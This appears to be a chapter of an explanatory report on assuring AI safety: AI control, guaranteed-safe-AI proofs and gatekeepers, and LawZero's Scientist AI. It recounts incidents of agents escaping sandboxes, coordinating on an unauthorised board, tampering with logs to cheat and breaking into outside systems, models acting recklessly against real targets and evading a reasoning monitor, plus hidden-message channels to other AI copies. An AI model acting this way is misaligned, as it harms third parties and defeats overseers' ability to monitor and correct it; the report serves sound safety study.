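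A commenter added that developers would use any such technique to build superintelligence faster as well as to make it safe. Shlegeris answered that this objection, right or wrong, applies to anything that gives AI developers more options. The commenter replied that it applies to most alignment plans that don't include a pause on building superintelligence. Shlegeris said that control isn't presented as a complete plan.

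About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects that early systems are unlikely to scheme, or that their scheming will be easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Suppose, for illustration, that early systems carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and later ones a 50 per cent risk. The chance of avoiding both is then 45 per cent. If control halves the early risk, that chance rises to 47.5 per cent. If other research instead cuts the later risk to 45 per cent, it rises to 49.5 per cent. But if control also makes early systems useful enough to bring about the same cut in later risk, control alone raises the chance to about 52 per cent. Shlegeris acknowledges that he has not justified a numerical estimate in detail.

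Wentworth's objection has little force against the coding company, whose claim concerns unauthorised actions over six months. It is much stronger against a developer that plans to rely on AI systems to solve alignment and has no good way to check their answers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, mainly to try to cheat on the test.

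*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board, and some tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheating. OpenAI chose the dates that defined the incident for the investigators.

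The incident is evidence against several assumptions a control argument might make. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. They were evidently better at finding attacks than the sandbox's testers. OpenAI now uses its own models to attack its network defences continuously. That should narrow the gap, although a model with a hidden objective might not report every flaw it finds.

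The agents also did not face some of the handicaps that Redwood Research had expected in 2024. They left messages for one another, so one agent's discovery helped the others, and they could build on earlier failures. Failed cheating also carried no extra penalty. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports an analysis by Brad Knox, of the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors, which found that the test gave the same failing mark to an agent it caught cheating as to one that admitted defeat.

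OpenAI also failed to monitor these tests, although it monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents used by its staff. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that adding the software and instructions used in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal.

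Better monitoring would not have been enough without a quick response. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that was. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

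Catching an attempt therefore helps only if someone who understands the warning can stop the agents. In the coding company's calculation, an alert that nobody acts on counts as a miss. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached when the report was published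 had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew that view in a later assessment. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. Its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far those rates carry over to real use, but they cannot support a claim that the models behave well.

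The same assessment tested whether safeguards would have stopped the three original incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Its monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. The coding company should therefore give its monitor the agent's actions and their effects, as well as the agent's explanation.

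Anthropic's first search had also missed some transcripts. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

These incidents don't fit either side of the argument over control very well, because they involved neither the patient scheming that control researchers worry about most nor slop. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Safeguards built to stop a scheming model can also stop a reckless one, because a blocked connection works whatever the model's motive. Control is therefore useful in more cases than Wentworth allows, though this doesn't answer his point about slop.

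According to Financiarul, Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Hugging Face attack was one of more than 100 similar incidents. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat.

### Making the tests themselves safe

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains why developers can no longer treat testing as safe just because the model has not yet reached the public. Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent that fails a test can change its approach to get a better score. It can plan again, try another tool or ask another agent for help, all within one run. If it can't solve the task as intended, a way out of the test environment may become useful to it.

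Testers also switch off some safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Lu proposes putting one boundary inside another, so that testers can relax safeguards within the inner sandbox while an outer layer that the agent can't alter continues to prevent real harm. A fairly basic outer control can sometimes restrain a very capable model. For example, testers can block an internet connection without understanding the agent's plan.

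Lu adds four measures. Several supervisors, human or AI, assess a risky action from different angles, although they may all overlook the same danger. A separate verifier checks that the controls work, which in Anthropic's case could have revealed the open connection. Monitors record what the agent does without sending their findings back to it, so that it has less reason to change its behaviour. A coordinated shutdown stops everything the agent has started or delegated, since stopping the agent alone may leave its programs running, but the shutdown can't undo harm that has already reached another organisation. Lu gives no data on how well the four measures work.

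The coding company needs such an arrangement for its own 300 attacks. It would be instructing an agent to steal customer records, so it should use invented records on a separate copy of its systems and have someone confirm that the copy cannot reach any outside system.

Stricter containment makes tests less realistic. OpenAI's agents escaped again in September 2026, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that the company suspended its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October. About three weeks later, OpenAI said the responsible approach is to train frontier models without internet access. Its models now use an "offline world", a large stored collection of web pages. Anthropic doubts that developers can faithfully simulate complex web research this way, and says isolating the training infrastructure would be difficult and expensive.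 A poor imitation of the web would also give a model one more clue that it is being tested.

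## Proving that a system meets a safety specification

AI control depends on a red team thinking of the attacks that a misaligned model might try. A proof can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. If programmers prove that a gateway never forwards data to an unapproved server, the result holds for every possible message, but only if the real gateway matches the one in the proof and the hardware works as the programmers assumed.

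### What the proof establishes

Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

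In the formal definition, the AI system is a *policy*, a rule that chooses the next action from what the system has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the probabilities of what happens next. If the modellers don't know the right probabilities, it can return a set of possibilities. The specification gives the policy a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that customer records leave the company. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system passes if the result falls within a permitted range.

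The result is always conditional on the world model. A verifier might prove that the coding agent has at most a 1 in 10 million chance per task of leaking records, provided the company's computers behave in one of the ways the world model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, which is demanding for any system that deals with people.

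Proving a specification that concerns only the system's outputs, such as "The agent never prints a password", does not require a world model. Proving "No outsider ever learns a password" does, because it also concerns what happens after the output. The model must describe who can read the output and what they could do with it.

A proof can cover the AI's actions instead of its internal workings. Advocates often propose a *gatekeeper*, a program that stands between the AI and the world. The AI submits each proposed action with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is correct. A proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it even if they can't understand the AI or follow the proof.

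### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find real failures but doubt that tests can show that no serious ones remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. In an extreme case, someone could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. Cryptographic methods can make the backdoor very hard to detect without the trigger, so more testing would barely help.

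Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little optimistic, since the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound of three per million miles. Either figure could become invalid if other drivers got used to these cars and drove more aggressively around them.

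Such a change could also invalidate a proof if its world model assumed that drivers would behave as before. Because the assumption is written down in the world model, people can challenge it or monitor whether it still holds. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers keep using cheap tests, which are available now, while research on stronger guarantees continues.

### How rigorous each component can be

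Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, partly written by AI, which human experts may audit in full | Models that provably agree with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
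| Safety specification | None, or a panel of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logical rules that use learned concepts | A complete statement of everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee, or a set of tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which examine the system's internal states | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof that people can read |

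The scale for verifiers also includes ordinary tests, at levels 1 to 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier searches the possible inputs and can calculate how much it has not yet covered.

A developer can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely. But a better verifier doesn't compensate for a poor world model, because even a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect applies only to that simulator.

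### A small certificate

A *certificate* is a mathematical object that implies a safety property and is easier to check than to find. Researchers have long used certificates to show that physical systems stay stable. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects AI to find certificates for systems too complicated for people to analyse by hand.

Suppose a controller has to keep the pressure in a tank below a limit. According to the world model, the pressure rises by one step with probability 0.4 each minute and falls by one step with probability 0.6. The limit is 20 steps above the starting pressure. The pressure tends to fall, but it could still rise enough to reach the limit. The specification sets a maximum probability of this happening, however long the controller runs.

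The certificate is 1.5ˣ, where x is the number of steps the pressure is above its starting level. It starts at 1.5⁰ = 1. Each minute it is multiplied by 1.5 with probability 0.4 or divided by 1.5 with probability 0.6. On average it is multiplied by 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so its expected value stays at 1.

If the pressure reaches the limit, the number is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. The number is never negative, so if more than one run in 3,325 reached the limit, those runs alone would push the average above 1. The chance of ever reaching the limit is therefore at most 1.5⁻²⁰, or about 0.03 per cent. Finding 1.5 takes some thought, but anyone can check it with one line of arithmetic.

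Suppose the world model is wrong and the pressure actually rises with probability 0.45. The chance of reaching the limit is then about 1.8 per cent, sixty times the certified figure, even though the proof is valid.

A more cautious modeller could assume only that the upward probability never exceeds 0.45, and let it vary from minute to minute. If the certificate uses 1.222 (0.55/0.45) in place of 1.5, its expected value stays constant when the probability is 0.45 and falls when it is lower. The modeller can then prove that the chance of the pressure reaching the limit is at most 1.8 per cent whenever the assumption holds. This guarantee is weaker but more likely to be true. If the modeller can't rule out a probability of 0.5, there is no useful guarantee, because at 0.5 the pressure is certain to reach the limit eventually.

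Leaving a fact out of a model can cause a larger error than getting a number wrong. Suppose a queue of security alerts starts empty, and at each step grows with probability 0.4 or shrinks with probability 0.6. Unlike the pressure, the queue can't fall below its starting level, so it never builds up a safe distance from the limit. It is certain to reach 20 eventually, after about 50,000 steps on average. A modeller who forgot that a queue can't be less than empty would still certify a 0.03 per cent chance of reaching 20.

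Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in practice with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the coding company treats each of the 500,000 tasks in its six-month claim as one step. To be 95 per cent sure of no violation, it would have to know that the world model is wrong on no more than about one task in 10 million.

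The company's 30,000 tests could not establish a rate that low for either the agent or the world model. The formula is pessimistic, since many errors in a model do no harm. But the company needs some other reason to trust the world model, such as that people designed the computers it describes and can look up how they work.

### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the most serious AI risks involve surroundings that are far too complex to model. He gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the computer fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes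 about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

Dickson also notes that self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash, although companies have spent heavily on making them safe. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so its absence suggests that it is very hard to produce.

Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, answers that a useful world model has to be correct but need not be exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) calls this a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The cautious version of the pressure certificate works this way.

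Biology is a difficult case for this reply. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson says predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

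Ammann proposes the narrower question of whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. Answering it means modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be safe.

This problem is much smaller than simulating a body, but still very hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology such proposals require is "so wildly past the state of the art" that he has trouble describing it. A proof about infection would also miss other dangers. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

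Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests a more practical approach in a comment on Ammann's response. A board of biologists would list the sequences that a DNA synthesis machine is allowed to make, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would then be about a machine that people designed. The biologists could still approve a harmful sequence by mistake, but an AI system couldn't get the machine to make an unlisted one as long as the machine worked as the proof assumed.

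### Modelling people

The problem gets worse when the outcome depends on people. To prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation, someone would have to model everyone who might read or repeat its answers. Even a real photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

Ammann largely concedes this and doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots. It suits areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Where people are involved, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should allow a set of possible human behaviours and that the proof should cover all of them. This is safe if the set is wide enough, but if it allows people to do anything, they could cause harm whatever the AI did, and the verifier might reject every useful action.

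Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that advocates cite closed, well-understood areas when they argue that proofs are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced general AI when they argue that proofs are important. He acknowledged that these are often different people. The criticism is fair to make of anyone who hopes that proof will make a general-purpose assistant safe. It is weaker against those who want to protect power grids and computer networks from such an assistant.

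Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to take control from people would need to carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can predict the world well enough to do that, they reason, world models accurate enough for a safety proof must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, so it could succeed with a much less complete model than a proof covering every plan would require. Even if an AI did have an accurate world model, people might not be able to audit it.

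Their other reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is true and useful to a reviewer, but tests on a real system can reveal a fact that everyone forgot to write down. For example, a few months of ordinary operation would show that the number of alerts in the queue never falls below zero.

Dickson reads the advocates as promising that complex AI systems will never fail. Martinez Suñé replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero. The definition in the 2024 paper supports this reply, since it allows for limits such as the 0.03 per cent in the pressure example. But the name "guaranteed safe" makes it easy to read the claim as Dickson does.

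### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define "harm" mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word is vague and that whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life. One option is to use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm. But a capable AI that searches for ways to keep the proxy low may find one that still causes harm.

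For example, the coding company might specify that its agent never sends customer records to an unapproved server. The company stores its code on an approved website, where some projects are public. The agent could copy customer records into a public project without violating the specification.

Developers could try to learn the specification from human choices instead. Many sets of preferences can explain the same choices, so developers may be unable to tell which set is right, even with unlimited data. A learned specification is also hard to inspect.

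Ammann replies that a specification needn't capture everything people value. It can list states the system must never enter, and engineers can specify separately what the system should achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it may be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than that of its parts. For example, a specification can require a car to keep a minimum distance from people, even though nobody can state mathematically what it means to recognise every pedestrian in a camera image.

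AI tools could also look for cases in which two versions of a specification disagree. In the coding example, a tool might find that only one version lets the agent copy customer records to an approved but public website. The company would then correct the rule to forbid this. But this only helps with the gaps that the tool finds.

A correct answer can also contain a hidden message. If an AI can choose among 1,024 equally acceptable versions of a program, its choice can convey 10 bits of information. A misaligned AI could use such choices to leave instructions for another copy of itself. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. Alternatively, the specification could limit how much information the choice can convey.

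Requiring a unique answer may work for some optimisation problems, but most coding tasks have a huge number of correct solutions. A commenter on Ammann's response noted that an AI could also send a hidden message through the time it takes to answer. The coding company is therefore unlikely to rule out hidden messages by proof.

### Large neural networks

Another objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that it is intractable to prove anything useful about the billions of numbers in a large language model. Researchers can prove limits on how some small neural networks behave, but Omohundro agrees that these methods are unlikely to be practical for today's large models.

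Ammann largely agrees too, but says the objection doesn't address the main proposal. A gatekeeper checks what the AI proposes to do and doesn't need to know how the AI arrived at it. As Ammann acknowledges, this makes the approach similar to AI control, which also tries to get useful work from a model that nobody trusts. A gatekeeper can stop a model with a hidden objective from breaking the specification, but it can't show that the model has no such objective.

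Max Tegmark, a physicist and another co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a different route in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers, then wrote ordinary Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It is much harder to see how anyone could extract a program that writes software as well as the coding agent does. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a good model of the world may often be simpler than a capable policy. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

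### Checks while the system runs

Since a world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the model predicts. If the two differ, the system hands over to a simpler backup controller. Switching off is not always safe. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway still needs something to steer it to the side of the road.

In the tank example, the monitor could call the backup controller when the pressure reaches 10 steps above the start. If the world model is right, this happens in about 1.7 per cent of runs. If the true upward probability is 0.45, it happens in about 13 per cent. If the backup then fails to bring the pressure down in one of every 100 such runs, the chance of reaching the limit falls from 1.8 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. This improvement would disappear if the backup relied on the same wrong assumption.

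The monitor can also make the proof easier. In a design Ammann describes, engineers prove only that the backup could still bring the system back to safety for the next two steps or so, and don't have to prove that the main controller will always be safe. If the next steps might take the system to a state from which the backup couldn't recover it, the backup takes over. The proof therefore covers only a very short period, which answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only briefly.

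This works for the coding agent if the harm is reversible. A backup procedure can recover from a bad deletion by restoring the files from a recent copy. But the company can't undo a leak once an outsider has read customer records, so it has to prevent the first harmful step.

Hatfield-Dodds told Ammann that runtime monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. He has a point about the word "guarantee", but when a proof depends on assumptions, people have good reason to check them. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A proof that assumed no connection would have been worthless, but a simple check for a connection would have revealed the mistake.

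Dickson adds that people need to know whether the machine they are using matches the one described in the proof, since it might contain a manufacturing fault or a secret change. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves report that attackers have got into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. Ammann suggests combining proofs with cryptographic checks and hardware that reveals tampering. A customer who uses a model over the internet can do little to verify a proof about the developer's computers, so the coding company should seek proofs about equipment it controls.

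### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the most direct attempt to find out whether gatekeepers are feasible. The £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Ammann says it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to use that result to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

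The work had three parts. Some teams would develop the mathematics and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to build AI that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the finished gatekeeper to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million project in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model over the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Specialised AI for writing proofs seemed less valuable if general models could soon do the work. He also thought that ARIA would, more likely than not, have failed to find a suitable team. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools, which it now wanted to extend to software, hardware and other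 areas.

ARIA then changed the programme's applications, which were meant to show that a gatekeeper could be a much safer way to offer AI than a general chatbot. It dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

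By May 2026 Ammann thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA wants AI agents to produce software with machine-checked proofs, and invites teams to build security-critical components in eight-week cycles. Each team must state which kinds of attack its proofs cover, and a separate red team then attacks the components.

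ARIA dropped the deployments that were meant to test gatekeepers, so the programme has not shown that they fail. It did show that a technically sound gatekeeper would not be enough, because developers also have to use it, and they have little reason to if customers can get a capable model without one. The new programme doesn't need AI companies to cooperate, since the owner of a computer network can install verified software without them.

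Hatfield-Dodds had called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair when the main paper was less than a year old. A verified component that survived ARIA's red team would demonstrate secure software, but not the larger claim about controlling advanced AI in the physical world.

### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification of software already works. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used verified components such as seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system). According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The main obstacle has been the amount of skilled work it takes, which grows quickly with the size of the system.

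AI could do much of that work. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training method in which one model translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements while another tries to prove them. Each successful proof provides more training material. Ammann reported in 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent within a year.

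A reviewer doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because an independent checker can reject the proof if it contains any mistake. This is an unusual advantage when the AI may be misaligned. Dalrymple told ARIA that such proofs are also much harder to game than ordinary software tests, since the code has to be correct in every case, not just those the testers chose.

But the AI can still satisfy a bad specification. Suppose the company wants a program that sorts a list, but its specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does will be valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

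As proofs take less effort, people will need to spend more of their time on specifications and assumptions. Dickson expects AI to help much less with this, at least until it is so capable that the help comes too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed it up soon, but wouldn't automate it completely, because a misaligned assistant could introduce an error that favoured its own aims. If proofs had taken 90 per cent of the effort, eliminating that effort would reduce the total tenfold. To reduce it further, people would have to write and check specifications faster.

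A company can also reuse a proof about a gatekeeper when the model behind it changes. The coding company has to repeat its tests after each model update, but a proof that the gateway blocks unapproved servers still holds because it doesn't depend on the model.

### What the coding company could prove now

The coding company can't prove that its agent has no hidden objective or will never do anything the company would object to, but it could prove useful properties of the much simpler software that limits what the agent can do. Dalrymple and colleagues list some tasks like this, such as building a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, among the easiest early uses of the approach.

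The company's claim covers three serious actions, and a proof could help with each.

| Serious action | What the company could prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing customer records | The agent can't open the records without permission, and the gateway sends data only to approved servers | An agent with permission copies the records to an approved server that outsiders can read |
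| Switching off a security check in live software | No change to the check takes effect without a named employee's digital signature | The employee signs a change without understanding it |
| Destroying data | The storage system keeps a copy of every deleted or altered file for 30 days, whatever the agent does | The hardware fails, or nobody notices the damage for 30 days |

These proofs would still require specialists, even with help from AI. In November 2025, Dalrymple chose a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration, but it still had to be built. The company could limit the work by starting from existing verified components and proving only the few rules it needs.

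Some of the agent's own work may also be suitable. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to translate programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The original program largely serves as the specification, because the new program must do the same thing. A proof could also rule out certain known kinds of security flaw. But most of the company's tasks have no such ready-made specification. A request to make a web page easier to use, for example, would be very hard to formalise.

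Proofs about permissions would also make the company's tests more informative. If a proof ruled out serious actions in the 99 per cent of tasks that don't involve customer records, the company could use all 30,000 tests on the rest. If none of those tests produced a serious action, the results would support an upper bound of 1 serious action per million tasks overall, which is still ten times the company's limit.

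## Building a system so that the danger does not arise

The gateway that the coding company could verify is a safeguard that doesn't change the agent's aims. *Safety by design* means choosing what to build, and how to train it, so that a given danger doesn't arise. A family worried about bleach can lock it in a cupboard, but someone may leave the cupboard open. If the family cleans with vinegar instead, there is no bleach to lock up.

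A design usually removes one danger and leaves others. If developers train a model without material on weapons, it may be unable to help build them, but it can still delete the wrong files. People can also undo a design, for example by later training the model on that material. A reviewer should ask which danger the design removes and what could bring it back.

### Two older designs

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, and which start out unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, because someone who reaches for the off switch probably knows something about their own preferences that the machine doesn't.

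Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent's plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth £10 to the company and a 20 per cent chance of costing it £30. Going ahead without asking is worth £2 on average. Asking first is worth £7.20, even if the company mistakenly rejects one good plan in ten, because it rejects the harmful ones. But if the agent is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth £9.60 and asking is worth only £8.91. The agent then has no incentive to ask, so it will go ahead even when its confidence is mistaken.

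Another option is to build narrow systems without open-ended goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest limiting a system's knowledge to one field and restricting the actions it can take. A program that only translates old code into a newer language does not need customer records and has no way to reach them. The coding company could use such a program, but it would need another tool for each other kind of work its agent now does.

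*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its tendency to pursue goals, and its intelligence. It argues that removing any one of these greatly reduces the risk. A narrow system knows less and can take fewer actions. Russell's machine keeps all three parts but has a different kind of goal. Scientist AI is an attempt to keep the intelligence and remove the goals.

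### What Scientist AI is for

Scientist AI comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the International AI Safety Report. The main argument for its safety is in a July 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace misalignment to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Models may pick it up by imitating text written by people, who have goals. Training that rewards answers for pleasing people may then strengthen it.

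LawZero's alternative is a *Predictor*, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. It can predict that a thief will lie without having any reason to lie itself.

A trustworthy Predictor would fill a gap in AI control, which otherwise has to rely on monitors too weak to scheme. Bengio said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero hopes to build a monitor that is capable and free of hidden objectives.

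### Recording who said what

Ordinary language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, whether or not the text is true. LawZero would convert the text into true statements before training, a process it calls *contextualisation*. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the training data would record that the website made the claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would go in as plain facts.

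If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model that imitates text would become more likely to repeat them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a model trained on contextualised data would instead learn more about the people who make the claim. Such a model would also treat a story about a robot that resists being switched off as evidence about what authors write, which should make it less likely to copy the robot.

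Training also makes the Predictor estimate whether each recorded claim is true. Suppose a programmer writes a comment in the coding company's software saying that a function never exposes customer records, and the Predictor initially assigns this claim a probability of 70 per cent. If programmers write such comments on 90 per cent of safe functions and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 78 per cent. If the programmer then pastes the comment into a hundred other files, the copies barely change the probability, because they all result from the same person's belief.

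Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Deciding what counts as a fact can be difficult. A careful developer might have to record even a computer log entry as a claim, although it looks like a direct measurement, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs.

### A Predictor that estimates probabilities

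The Predictor's training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that someone would reach by starting with a prior belief and updating it correctly on all the data. For a statement y in a context x, the posterior after n records is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the dataset. The prior would favour simpler accounts of what causes what. If two theories fit the data equally well, the posterior averages their predictions, giving more weight to the one that the prior favours.

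Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so the Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate it. A score called the *loss* measures its distance from the posterior and is zero only if the two agree on every question. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05.

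For harder questions, a component called the *Explainer* proposes statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several sets of them. Misleading arguments from the Explainer do little harm as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally.

A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. More computing power should bring it closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself may be far from the truth if the data are poor. For example, even a perfectly trained Predictor may underestimate a new kind of attack if the dataset contains nothing about it.

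### Training that ignores the consequences of answers

Another problem would arise if training rewarded a Predictor for forecasts that came true after release, because it would then have an incentive to bring about the outcomes it predicted. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to make accurate predictions. The player could predict a defeat and then play badly.

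The remedy is *consequence invariance*, which requires that training never depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. The developers train it on a fixed dataset. They must not choose between versions based on what each version's answers led to in the world, though they can record those events as data for a later training run. This rules out rewarding answers that users like, as well as the common commercial practice of keeping whichever version makes customers happier.

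The Predictor still has to predict the effects of its answers. Its training therefore includes hypothetical questions, such as how likely an event would be if the system released a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the Predictor answers these questions accurately is still an open problem.

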